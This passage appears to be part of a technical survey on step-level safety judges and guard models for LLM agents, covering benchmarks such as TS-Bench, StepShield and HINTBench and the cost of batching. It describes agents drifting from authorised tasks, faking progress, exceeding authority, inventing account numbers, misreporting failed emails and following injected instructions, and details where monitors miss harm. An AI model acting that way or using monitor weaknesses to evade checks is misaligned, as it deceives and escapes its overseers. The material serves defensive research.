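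### Runs in which every step looks ordinary

More history helps only if the judge can identify what matters in it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* tests this with runs where an agent gradually moves away from the task the user authorised. For example, the agent might open extra files to "verify related context" without ever making a call that looks dangerous.

The test set has 248 runs of office, finance and hospital-data tasks, averaging 7.9 steps per run. Of these, 80 are harmless. In 81, the agent leaves the authorised task at a marked step, which the paper calls drift. In the other 87, called pseudo-consistency, the agent appears to make progress without doing what the task requires, or carries on after finishing.

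The paper tested the R-Judge prompt with one step and with up to three steps, and adapted AgentAuditor to judge the complete record. The table shows averages over three models and three kinds of task.

| Method | F1 on drift | F1 on pseudo-consistency | Harmless runs left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge prompt, one step | 28.6% | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge prompt, up to three steps | 32.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
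| AgentAuditor, complete record | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| The paper's own monitor | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |

Showing the judge more of the run hardly changed the result. But the two judge prompts tell the judge to assess whether the agent's behaviour is safe, while the labels record whether the agent is still doing the authorised task. An agent that reads an unnecessary file may be judged safe but labelled as drifting. The experiment therefore shows only that history doesn't help when the judge is assessing something different from what the labels record. History could still help a judge that is told to check whether the agent is doing the authorised task.

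The paper's own monitor starts by asking a language model what the task requires. After each step, another call to the model records whether the step fits the agent's role, serves the user's goal and rests on evidence. A fixed formula turns these answers into a deviation score *u* and adds it to a running total *s*:

s at step t = γ × (s at step t − 1) + u at step t.

The published scores imply that γ is about 0.85, so old deviations gradually count for less. In one run, the user asks the agent to set the volume to maximum. The agent finishes the task at step 4 but keeps running checks that look reasonable. The deviation scores for steps 5 to 7 are 0.47, 0.38 and 0.54, each below the alarm limit of 0.65. The running total rises from 0.47 to 0.78 and then 1.20, passing the limit at step 6. In a similar finance run, the total stops at 0.64, so the monitor raises no alarm.

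Keeping a running total gives a judge of single actions some memory with little extra computation. However, the kinds of drift in the test set match the three things the monitor measures, which gives it an advantage over the other methods. The monitor also depends on a visible sign that the task is complete. With GPT-4o, it caught 30 of 31 cases of pseudo-consistency in desktop tasks, but only 2 of 56 in finance and hospital-data tasks, where the agent mostly reads and reasons.

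### TS-Guard asks three questions about each call

A guard model can learn to judge single actions from labelled examples. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced a guard, TS-Guard, and a benchmark, TS-Bench. TS-Bench contains tool calls from existing tests of agent safety, each with the user's request, the available tools, the earlier steps and a label of safe, controversial or unsafe.

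TS-Guard is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a short analysis and then answers three questions:

- Is the user's request harmful?
- Is the proposed call connected to an attack in the history?
- Is the call safe to run?

Mou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those with higher rewards. An answer gets a reward of 1 if all three parts are correct and loses a third for each mistake. Training on all three questions produced a higher F1 and fewer false alarms than training on the safety rating alone.

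The table gives the recall and false-alarm rate, in per cent, of TS-Guard, GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 on TS-Bench's three test sets, with controversial calls counted as unsafe. AgentHarm contains harmful user requests. ASB includes harmful tools and several kinds of injection attack, and AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the data that agents read during ordinary tasks. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published accuracy, recall and number of calls.

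| Source of the calls | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 96.2 / 78 | 81.3 / 18 | 97.0 / 46 |
| ASB | 60.1 / 29 | 15.5 / 8 | 93.9 / 4 |
| AgentDojo | 100.0 / 62 | 21.9 / 4 | 89.5 / 7 |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call from AgentDojo but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that a planted instruction anywhere in the history was often enough for a judge to flag a harmless call. For example, the support agent might read a malicious email, ignore it and look up the customer's order. A judge that reacts to the email will block the lookup. TS-Guard's second question, whether the call is connected to the attack, addresses this problem.

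TS-Guard's results are less impressive on AgentHarm. Its F1 of 90.2% is the highest, but a judge that flagged every call would reach 83.6%, because 72% of the calls count as unsafe. TS-Guard flags 46% of the safe calls, and Llama Guard 3 has a higher informedness (0.63 against 0.51). TS-Guard's very strong result on ASB may also be partly due to training on similar material, since Mou and colleagues trained it on three of ASB's ten subject areas and tested it on the other seven.

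### StepGuard learns from runs that share a history

*StepGuard* addresses the same problem through its training data. The 4-billion-parameter model, also released as AgentDoG-Step, receives the user's request, the available tools, the earlier steps and the proposed call. It returns an analysis, a verdict and the source of any risk.

A language model produces the training data by planning and simulating a run with one chosen unsafe action. It then keeps everything before that action and generates two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses the risky action and one where it recognises the danger and completes the task safely. A fourth, separate run uses the same tools for a harmless purpose.

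The first three runs have identical histories up to the decisive action, so the guard can't learn to distinguish them by history alone. The fourth discourages the guard from treating certain tools as unsafe in themselves. In the main batch, which covered injected instructions, only 31% of the generated groups passed the quality checks.

The model first learned from 3,000 written examples, after which it caught 91.1% of unsafe cases but passed only 69.3% of safe ones. A second stage used reinforcement learning on 4,000 more. The model received half the reward for a correct verdict and the other half for also naming the right source of risk. This stage gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately at the time. The final model caught 86.4% of unsafe cases and passed 78.4% of safe ones, so much of the gain on safe cases was offset by more missed unsafe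 ones.

The table compares models on single actions from TS-Bench and on complete runs from three other benchmarks.

| Model | Single actions: accuracy / F1 | Complete runs: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% / 83.3% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| AgentDoG guard, 4B | 52.5% / 61.1% | 74.1% / 77.8% |
| TS-Guard, 7B | 84.0% / 79.9% | 71.5% / 58.4% |
| StepGuard, 4B | 84.8% / 84.1% | 83.0% / 83.3% |

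A guard trained for one of these tasks can be poor at the other. AgentDoG, which learned from complete runs, is barely better than chance at judging single actions. TS-Guard, which learned from single actions, is poor at judging complete runs. StepGuard was trained on equal numbers of both kinds of example and does about equally well on each. GPT-5.4 also handles both, without special training as a guard.

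The single-action scores average results from two very different tests. On calls from AgentDojo, StepGuard is 95.7% accurate, compared with 73.0% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 does better on calls from AgentHarm, at 82.2% against StepGuard's 73.8%. These calls often come from openly harmful requests, and Llama Guard was designed to recognise harmful text. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training raised its F1 on AgentHarm by 7.8 points. This test leaves out the controversial calls, so its scores are not comparable with those from *ToolSafe*.

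StepGuard still has trouble with context. The researchers read all 575 of its remaining mistakes, across single actions and complete runs. Of the 307 false alarms, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% were cases in which the agent had handled a suspicious input safely. Of the 268 misses, 17.5% involved harm that built up over several steps, and about as many involved tools whose effects the guard had misunderstood.

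### TraceSafe tests judges with altered calls

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark with exact labels by altering successful runs. Five models carried out tasks from a collection that tests whether models use tools correctly, and the researchers kept only the runs without errors. For each step, software checked which of 12 faults could plausibly occur there, then introduced one and cut the run off at the affected call. The benchmark contains more than 1,000 such records. It is meant only to test judges and provides no training signal.

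The judge receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier steps and the proposed call. It can detect many of the faults only by comparing these parts. In one type, the software deletes a value from the user's request and the agent invents a replacement. If the support agent pays an $80 refund to an account number that the customer never gave, the call looks complete, and the judge can tell that the number is made up only by checking the request.

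Chen and colleagues tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guards, and the general models consistently did better. A judge's score correlated strongly with its skill at reading structured data (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This makes sense because the evidence in this test may be one wrong field in a tool call.

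Some faults in TraceSafe are technical errors rather than safety problems, such as an unnecessary argument or a tool description with a missing data type. These faults can make an agent unreliable, but an operator may not want to stop a run for them. A low score could therefore mean that a judge misses real dangers or that it ignores technical errors, so the results for each type of fault are more informative than the total.

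Judges also became more accurate as the TraceSafe runs grew longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool descriptions dominate a short record, while a longer one shows more of what the agent does. This is consistent with the finding that judges miss more in very long logs, since a few extra steps can add useful evidence, while hundreds of thousands of tokens can make that evidence hard to find.

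### Stopping the run or asking for another action

The response to a flag affects how much useful work the agent completes. Mou and colleagues compared two responses, using TS-Guard as the judge in both. LlamaFirewall, an existing defence, ends the run when it detects an attack. Their own system, TS-Flow, adds the guard's answer to the agent's context and lets the agent choose a different action.

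The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent under attack. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. For ASB, the figures cover only attacks planted in tool results.

| Response to a flag | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded / user tasks completed | ASB: attacks succeeded / user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% / 26.9% | 80.0% / 48.0% |
| End the run | 1.0% / 20.8% | 5.5% / 46.6% |
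| Ask for another action | 1.2% / 42.8% | 6.2% / 49.0% |

Both responses stopped most attacks, but on AgentDojo the agent completed about twice as many user tasks when it could try again. LlamaFirewall also filters inputs with a second model, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The advantage of retrying still makes sense, because a user whose mailbox contains one malicious email usually wants the agent to ignore it and finish the task.

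The amount of explanation the agent receives also matters. In a test on ASB with a smaller agent, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received TS-Guard's full answer and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. The full answer also raised the share of completed user tasks from 52.5% to 58.1%. An agent that has mistaken a planted instruction for a real one can correct itself more easily if it knows what went wrong.

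StepGuard blocks the call and prompts the agent to reconsider without giving a reason. In live tests with a Qwen3.6 agent, this reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did without a guard. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. Completion fell further on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

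Hiding the reasons could help against an agent deliberately pursuing a harmful goal, because the agent could learn from an explanation what to change in its next attempt. Neither paper tests this. An operator could give the agent a brief reason, keep the full analysis for human reviewers, and pass the decision to a person after repeated refusals.

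## Reviewing several planned actions in one call

An agent can plan several actions at once and submit them together for approval. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the model returns a list of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. The developer's software runs them in order, and the model gets a new screenshot only after the last one. An earlier version of the tool returned one action per call.

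A judge could check all the planned actions in a single call. This uses fewer tokens than one call per action, because the judge processes its instructions and the user's request only once. It also lets the judge consider each action alongside those that follow it. But the judge has to assess the later actions without the results of the earlier ones.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that check a complete plan before anything runs from systems that check each action just before it runs, or at most a fixed number of actions ahead. Claude Code sends tool calls to a classifier one at a time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but one tool call can contain a chain of shell commands, which the classifier treats as a single action.

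### Matched plans that differ in one action

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured how the number of actions reviewed together affects a judge's accuracy. Logs of natural runs are poorly suited to measuring this, because longer stretches tend to come from harder tasks and to contain different errors in different places. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), for example, labels the steps of natural runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, but it has no correct copy of each faulty run, so it can't be used to test whether a judge would reject the correct copy too.

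Han and colleagues made such copies from customer-service tasks at an online shop:

1. They took a correct plan and chose one write, meaning an action that changes data, such as an exchange or a cancellation.
2. They replaced it with a wrong write, using real order, item and customer numbers from the test shop's database. They ran the wrong write on a copy of the database and kept it only if the shop's software accepted it, so ordinary software checks would not catch the error.
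3. They kept the original plan as the clean twin, which is identical except for that write.
4. From each version they cut windows of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 actions, all ending at the chosen write. The judge sees actions before the window as completed, with their results, and actions inside it as planned, without results.
5. The judge assessed every window in a separate call, so it never saw the twins together.

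Of the 200 wrong writes, 40 affect another customer's order or account. Another 100 get a detail of the request wrong, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer didn't ask for. The other 60 are changes nobody requested.

Suppose the chosen write is action 12. With a window of one, the judge sees the results of the first 11 actions and the planned write. With a window of eight, it sees the results of the first four actions and the plan for actions 5 through 12. The task, the error and its position at the end of the window stay the same, so only the window can explain a change in the verdict. The clean twin shows whether the judge is reacting to the error or rejecting long windows in general.

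### Recall and false alarms rise together

The table shows the retail results for two of the six judges. Because the rates are rounded, the gap between them can differ from informedness in the last digit.

| Actions in window | Llama-3.3-70B: recall / false alarms | Llama: informedness | Claude Opus 4.8: recall / false alarms | Claude: informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% / 41.9% | 0.346 | 98.5% / 3.2% | 0.953 |
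| 2 | 79.5% / 19.4% | 0.602 | 100% / 19.4% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 89.5% / 54.8% | 0.347 | 100% / 32.3% | 0.677 |
| 5 | 91.5% / 80.6% | 0.108 | 100% / 74.2% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97.0% / 93.5% | 0.035 | 100% / 100% | 0 |

Choosing a window length by Llama's recall alone would lead to windows of eight, but at that length Llama also rejects 29 of the 31 clean plans. Choosing by F1 would lead to the same mistake. F1, calculated from these results, is higher for windows of eight (91.7%) than for windows of two (87.1%) because 200 of the 231 test items are faulty. Claude separates good plans from bad ones almost perfectly when it reviews a single action, but it rejects every plan of eight actions.

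All six judges had their highest informedness at one or two actions, and none scored above 0.035 at eight. It is less clear whether one or two is better. Llama's false alarms fell by more than half when the window grew from one action to two, and Han and colleagues attribute many of its single-action false alarms to mismatches that did not exist. In one case it rejected an exchange although the requested and proposed items were identical. But adding meaningless filler to the single-action prompt also cut false alarms, to 22.6%, so the second action may not explain the improvement.

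The small number of clean plans adds to this uncertainty. The construction requires a write with at least seven actions before it, which occurs in only 31 places in the 114 retail tasks. The 200 faulty plans share those places. For Llama at two actions, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 9% to 36%. The collapse at eight actions is still much too large to be due to chance.

Placing every error at the end of the window probably makes long windows look better than they are. In windows of eight, Qwen2.5-14B caught every error in the last position but only 24% of those in the fourth. Llama's recall fell much less, from 97% to 88%.

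The second domain, AppWorld, has tasks that span several apps, with 190 faulty and 200 clean plans.

| Actions in window | Llama-3.3-70B: recall / false alarms | Llama: informedness | Claude Opus 4.8: recall / false alarms | Claude: informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% / 32.0% | 0.501 | 96.8% / 31.0% | 0.658 |
| 2 | 91.6% / 58.0% | 0.336 | 99.5% / 62.0% | 0.375 |
| 3 | 93.2% / 61.0% | 0.322 | 98.4% / 63.5% | 0.349 |
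| 5 | 90.0% / 59.5% | 0.305 | 99.5% / 70.5% | 0.290 |
| 8 | 100% / 81.5% | 0.185 | 98.4% / 69.5% | 0.289 |

Every judge did best with a single action here, although Qwen2.5-14B did almost as well with two. The decline is milder than in retail, and part of it comes from the cut-off between approval and rejection. Han and colleagues also asked judges for the probability of an error and looked for the best cut-off at each length. In retail, judges still did poorly on long windows, and Llama's informedness at eight actions was only 0.205 even with the best cut-off. In AppWorld, Claude's informedness with the best cut-offs was 0.67 at one action and 0.59 at eight, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator with a strong judge might therefore be able to use longer windows on some tasks by setting a separate cut-off for each length.

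### The effect of missing results

The kettle refund shows why long windows make judging harder. If the agent submits only the refund, the log already contains the result of the eligibility check. If the agent submits every call from the identity check to the refund as one batch, the judge can see that a check is planned but not its result, so it can't tell a plan to pay a legitimate refund from a plan to pay it twice.

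The judges' stated reasons fit this explanation. Llama cited weak evidence or a missing result in 26% of its rejections of clean retail plans when windows held one or two actions, and in 59% when they held five or eight.

Han and colleagues tested the explanation by giving Llama the results that the earlier actions in the window had returned in the correct run. With eight actions per window, its false-alarm rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0% and its recall from 97.0% to 78.0%, so informedness rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Informedness was still slightly higher with two actions per window, at 0.599. In AppWorld, the same change raised informedness with eight actions from 0.185 to 0.349. The gain may have been smaller because 44% of the AppWorld results were empty, which left less to restore.

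Prompt length doesn't explain the problem. Prompts for long windows were shorter, with a median of 3,264 tokens for eight actions and 4,927 for one, because planned actions take up less space than results. When the researchers padded the eight-action prompts to the length of the single-action ones, Llama rejected 96.8% of clean plans.

Some of the false alarms may come from the judge following its instructions. Han and colleagues tell it not to reject an action merely because the plan looks unfinished or the judge is unsure. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) goes further, with a plan-reviewing prompt that approves by default. But Han and colleagues also require every important identifier in a write to appear in a named result, and they tell the judge to stop at any action that depends on the unseen result of another action in the window. A correct plan can break both rules when the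 lookup and the write are in the same batch.

Claude Code's classifier shows that a judge can work without results when its rules don't depend on them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool outputs. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its authority. It mainly checks whether the user authorised the action, which rarely requires a tool's output. However, it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Adding outputs and the agent's own messages made the classifier less accurate on the cases of exceeded authority.

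In a live system, a batch extends forward from the current state, so adding an action doesn't hide any existing results. Han and colleagues instead extend their windows backwards over a fixed plan, so each extension hides results the judge would otherwise have seen. As a check, they replaced the earlier actions in each window with actions a live agent had drafted from the same starting point. Llama's informedness still fell, from 0.458 at two actions to 0.077 at eight, though only 13 pairs were left at eight.

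False alarms were less common when the whole batch came from a live agent. Llama rejected 27.7% of 119 correct eight-action drafts from the agent, compared with 93.5% of the clean retail plans. The agent's drafts contain mostly lookups and rarely end in a write, which makes them easier to approve. They have no matching faulty versions, so informedness can't be calculated for them.

None of this is evidence against long chunks in post-hoc judging, because chunks of completed steps include their observations.

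### Attempts to repair long windows

The table compares how several changes affected informedness in retail. The untrained Qwen2.5-14B ran in a compressed form, so its "before" figures are only roughly comparable with those after training.

| Change | Judge | One action | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real results added | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.346, unchanged | 0.035 → 0.490 |
| Predicted results added | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.346, unchanged | 0.035 → 0.082 |
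| Four worked examples | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.332 → 0.623 | 0.045 → 0.402 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Qwen3-32B | 0.516 → 0.725 | 0.035 → 0.029 |
| Training on windows of one and two | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.277 → 0.620 | 0 → 0.040 |
| Training on all five lengths | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.277 → 0.690 | 0 → 0.625 |

A live system can't supply the real results because the actions haven't run yet, so the researchers had another model predict them. Its predictions matched 63% of the real values in windows of two actions but only 6.5% in windows of eight. At eight actions, the predicted results helped no more than filler of the same length as the real results. At five, they raised informedness from 0.108 to 0.299.

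For plans of eight actions, the worked examples cut the false alarm rate from 92.3% to 38.5% and recall from 96.9% to 78.6%. Han and colleagues conclude that the examples made the judge more lenient rather than better, because two examples of approved plans alone had a similar effect. Informedness still rose considerably, so examples are worth trying, but this test had only 26 clean plans.

Training worked well at eight actions only when it included long windows. The trained judge may also have learned to recognise the kinds of error that this construction produces, so an operator would need to test it on other errors.

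Letting the judge abstain was less useful. Llama abstained on 61% of clean windows of eight actions, and its informedness on the windows it did decide was only 0.177.

### What a larger batch saves

Han and colleagues estimate that a call costs about 655 tokens plus 135 for each action in the window. For a window of *L* actions, the cost per action is therefore

655 / L + 135.

This comes to 790 tokens for one action, 463 for two, 353 for three, 266 for five and 217 for eight. The fixed part shrinks as the window grows, so cost alone always favours a longer window. Their rule weighs this saving against the loss of accuracy. Extending the window from *L* to *L′* actions pays only if

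655 × (1/L − 1/L′) ≥ λ × (J(L) − J(L′)),

where J is informedness and λ is the number of tokens per action that the operator would spend to gain one full unit of it.

For Llama in retail, reviewing eight actions per call instead of two saves 246 tokens per action but lowers informedness by 0.567. The saving and the loss balance when λ is about 433, so the longer window is better only if 0.01 of informedness is worth less than about four tokens per action. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the longer window saves about $1.20 per thousand actions, but the judge then rejects nearly everything.

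The 655 tokens come from tasks that start with no history. If every call also resends a history like the one in the main test, the fixed token count per call is five to seven and a half times higher, and the break-even λ rises to between 2,159 and 3,259. Batching then saves more tokens, but an operator who prioritizes accuracy would still choose the short window.

Rejected plans also cost money. For a correct retail plan of eight actions, the researchers project that Llama uses about 5,200 tokens per completed task with windows of two and 26,900 with windows of eight, because it stops so many plans. With the lower false-alarm rates from live drafts, they project about 5,400 tokens with windows of two and 2,400 with windows of eight. Operators therefore need to know how often the judge rejects correct batches from their own agent before they can estimate what batching would save.

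An operator who doesn't want to give recall and false alarms equal weight can instead score each length by recall minus *w* times the false-alarm rate, with

w = ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where *b* is the share of windows that are faulty. If 10% are faulty and a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, *w* is 0.45. Windows of one or two were best for all three open-weight judges in both domains whenever *w* was at least 0.41. Below that, a longer window sometimes scored higher, but it beat rejecting every plan without a judge by at most 0.08.

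### Running only part of a batch

The agent can still plan in batches if the software can run part of a batch. Han and colleagues had Llama give a verdict on each action in a window in a single call. In clean windows of eight actions, 52% of the actions went ahead when the software ran only those before the first rejection, compared with 6.5% when any rejection blocked the whole window. After a partial run, the agent can plan again using the real results, which the judge also sees in the next call.

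*As Expected?* (2026) describes another way to stop partway through a batch. The agent predicts the result of each action when it writes the batch, and the software compares each real result with its prediction. If they don't match, it discards the remaining actions. After a lookup, the software also discards any later actions in the batch that aren't lookups, because the agent planned them without the new information.

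Under that rule, the support agent could submit the identity, order, policy and eligibility checks together, but it would have to propose the refund separately after receiving the results. OpenAI similarly advises stopping a batch before the first action that needs the user's confirmation, and asking about several risky actions together only if they are imminent and well defined.

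## Finding the first unsafe step and measuring delay

A judge can correctly label a run unsafe and still be no use for stopping the agent. It may flag a harmless earlier step, or flag the unsafe step only after the harm has occurred. A score for the whole run doesn't show either mistake.

Some guard models often flag unsafe runs late. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs, but only 24.4% by the last step at which stopping the agent would have prevented the harm.

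### Naming the step or taking the first flag

A post-hoc judge can read the whole run in one prompt and return the numbers of the unsafe steps. Later events often make an earlier mistake easier to recognise, but the judge may name the step where the damage became visible instead of the step that caused it.

A pre-execution judge assesses the steps in order, and the first step it flags is its answer. A single false alarm before the first unsafe step therefore makes that answer wrong. A judge that caught every unsafe step but had an independent 5% chance of flagging each safe step would stop the agent at the right step in only 63% of runs that first become unsafe at step 10.

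In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to label every step of long computer-use runs. Their labels describe progress on the task rather than safety. They first called the judge once for each pair of a step and a subgoal, such as "create a slide at the end". Next they made one call per step and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had served, so the calls had to run one after another. In the final version, a single call labels the whole run, which averages 55 steps, each with a screenshot.

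The single call cost about $0.82 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was 94.3% on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6%. It was 74.7% on whether a step made progress, compared with 94.1% for people. The paper does not give the accuracy of the earlier designs, so the single call is simpler but not necessarily more accurate. The prompt also lists the subgoals in the order the agent should complete them, but a safety judge has no list of what will go wrong.

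### Detecting a risky run is easier than locating the risky steps

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests both tasks on the same safety data. Its 596 runs average 24.0 steps and contain no attacks, so any mistake is the agent's own, such as transferring money without confirming the account or reporting an email as sent after the tool returned an error. A model made most of the risky runs by altering safe runs at one to three points. Three people then reviewed each candidate, and only runs that all three accepted stayed in the benchmark.

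The judge returns a verdict, the position of each step it finds risky and the kind of violation there. A position counts as correct if it is within three steps of a labelled step. The table covers the 536 synthetic runs. The first row gives results for people who had trained on the annotation guidelines but had not seen the labels.

| Judge | Risky runs: recall / false alarms | Locating risky steps: F1 | Locating them with the right category: F1 |
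|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% / 11.0% | 89.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% / 24.3% | 59.4% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% / 11.8% | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% / 40.4% | 56.2% | 44.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0% / 15.4% | 55.9% | 43.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 87.5% of the risky runs but located only 58.6% of the risky steps, and about 40% of the steps it named were not near a labelled one. The three-step allowance is generous, since a random guess among the 12 agent actions in a 24-message run would match a particular risky step about a quarter of the time. The prompt numbers tool results as well as agent actions, so where the two alternate, the allowance covers the risky step and one agent action on each side.

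Part of the gap comes from a difference between the tasks. Risky runs have about 2.3 labelled steps each, and a judge needs to notice only one of them to get the verdict right. The localisation score requires the judge to find all of them, so it doesn't show how often a judge finds the first one.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the prompt's five broad categories with twelve specific ones, Qwen3-32B's F1 for locating steps rose from 37.0% to 51.3%, but GPT-5.5's fell from 56.2% to 52.3%. Extended thinking hardly helped Sonnet, which scored 59.9% without it and 60.1% with the largest thinking budget.

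The guard models were tested only on detection because their standard prompts provide no way to return a step number. An AgentDoG guard caught 96% of the risky runs but also flagged 93% of the safe ones. Its accuracy of 73.3% is slightly below the 74.6% that a judge would get by flagging every run. Llama Guard 3 caught 10.5% of the risky runs, and ShieldGemma caught 0.25%.

Wang and colleagues tested judges on partial runs by cutting each risky run off after its first risky action and mixing these with partial safe runs. GPT-5.5 had the highest recall of the general models, but its recall fell from 85.5% on complete runs to 45.0% on partial ones. Sonnet's recall fell to 40.3%, and its false-alarm rate fell to 6.5%. Much of the judges' success on complete runs therefore seems to depend on later evidence, such as the consequences of a mistake or further mistakes, which a judge doesn't have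 when it checks an action before execution.

### How StepShield measures timing

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to test when a judge flags harmful behaviour. It contains 9,429 runs of coding agents. The researchers began with 127 patterns of harmful behaviour, drawn from security databases, reports of AI failures and their own monitoring of agents at work. The patterns cover data theft, unauthorised access rights, misuse of computing power, malicious software packages, destruction, and hidden backdoors.

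GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote the runs as text, without an agent carrying out the tasks. The prompt gave the task and a length of 3 to 20 steps. For an unsafe run, it also gave the violation and the step where the violation should begin, which was never the first or last. Every unsafe run has a safe counterpart with the same task. The steps before the violation are not identical in the two versions, so differences in wording could also help or mislead a judge.

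A second model independently classified each run and marked where the violation began. People with security experience reviewed the runs where its classification differed from the intended label, and a fifth of the rest.

The judge sees each action before it executes, and only its first flag counts. If *r* is the first unsafe step and *d* is the step the judge flags, the benchmark's main measures are

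early detection rate = detected unsafe runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3 / all detected unsafe runs

mean gap = average of (d − r) over detected unsafe runs.

Suppose that the violation begins at step 6 in each of five runs:

| Run | First flag | Gap | Early detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 6 | 0 | Yes |
| B | Step 8 | +2 | Yes |
| C | Step 11 | +5 | No, too late |
| D | Step 2 | −4 | No, nothing unsafe has happened |
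| E | None | None | Left out of both measures |

The early detection rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is 80%, so the judge caught 40% of all unsafe runs within the window (0.5 × 0.8). The mean gap is (0 + 2 + 5 − 4) / 4 = 0.75 steps, which makes the timing look better than it was because the early flag in run D partly cancels the late one in run C. An evaluator would learn more from the full distribution of gaps.

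"Early" also overstates how quickly run B was flagged. The flag comes two steps after the unsafe action, which is soon enough to interrupt a long theft of data but too late to stop an email. For irreversible actions, the useful figure is the share of runs flagged at exactly step *r*.

### Good recall with poor timing

The main test used 216 runs, half of them unsafe, from incident patterns not used to develop the detectors. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, given a list of violation types, some examples and the five previous steps. The researchers compared it with 847 text-matching rules, 23 broader constraints (such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted folder), and a cascade that combined the rules with the judge. The last column is recall multiplied by the early detection rate.

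| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early detection rate | Mean gap | Share of all unsafe runs caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 | 85% |
| Text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 | 20% |
| Constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 | 2% |
| Rules, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 | 30% |

The rules' recall was nearly as high as the judge's, but on average their first flag came five steps before anything unsafe happened, because they matched harmless code. Felicia and colleagues conclude that the rules' timing was no better than chance, which they put at 24%. The rules may have done worse than chance, because with the run lengths and starting points the paper describes, a randomly chosen step would fall in the window in about 37% of runs. A detector that flags often can easily do worse than a random guess, since its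 first flag tends to come early.

The judge's median gap was zero, and only 7% of its detections came before the first unsafe step. All its detections of malicious packages, destruction and misuse of computing power were early by the paper's definition, compared with 72% for unauthorised access rights, which an agent can acquire through small changes that resemble ordinary maintenance. These rates are imprecise because there were only about 18 unsafe runs of each kind.

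Different models reached similar results in different ways. The o4-mini model raised only one false alarm on the 108 safe runs. It missed 12% of unsafe runs, but 97% of its detections were early, so it also caught about 85% of all unsafe runs early.

These strong results did not hold on the larger paired set of 1,278 runs. There the GPT-4.1 mini judge flagged 36.4% of safe runs, caught 62% of unsafe ones and had an early detection rate of 59%. The rules flagged only 18.6% of safe runs. The paper's explanation is that developers had written the rules with the same incident patterns, which made the safe runs easy for the rules and unusually hard for the judge. That could explain the rules' improvement, but not why the judge also missed many more unsafe runs.

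If 8.1% of runs are unsafe, as in the benchmark's full test set, the judge's precision is 60% with the error rates from the small set and 13% with those from the large set. An operator cannot tell from *StepShield* which precision to expect.

### The effect of lookback and run length

The lookback test used the larger set. The prompt always included the current step, plus none, three, five or all of the steps before it.

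| Earlier steps shown | Early detection rate | Recall | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 58% | 510 ms |
| Three | 0.56 | 60% | 620 ms |
| Five | 0.59 | 62% | 710 ms |
| All | 0.55 | 60% | 850 ms |

Felicia and colleagues recommend a lookback of five and suggest that older steps distract the judge, but the evidence for this is weak. Each early detection rate rests on fewer than 400 detected runs, so the 4-point difference between a lookback of five and the full history could be due to chance. Runs have at most 20 steps, and a lookback of five already includes the full history for the first six. The paper also doesn't report false alarms for each lookback, so a longer history might have reduced them.

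The benefit of showing some history is better supported, but it is also small, possibly because the violations are mostly things like copying secrets to an outside address, which a judge can often recognise from the action itself. Violations of limits set by the user are harder to recognise from the action alone. In ScopeJudge, recall depended heavily on including the user's request, and a lookback of five would lose that request in any longer run unless the prompt repeated it.

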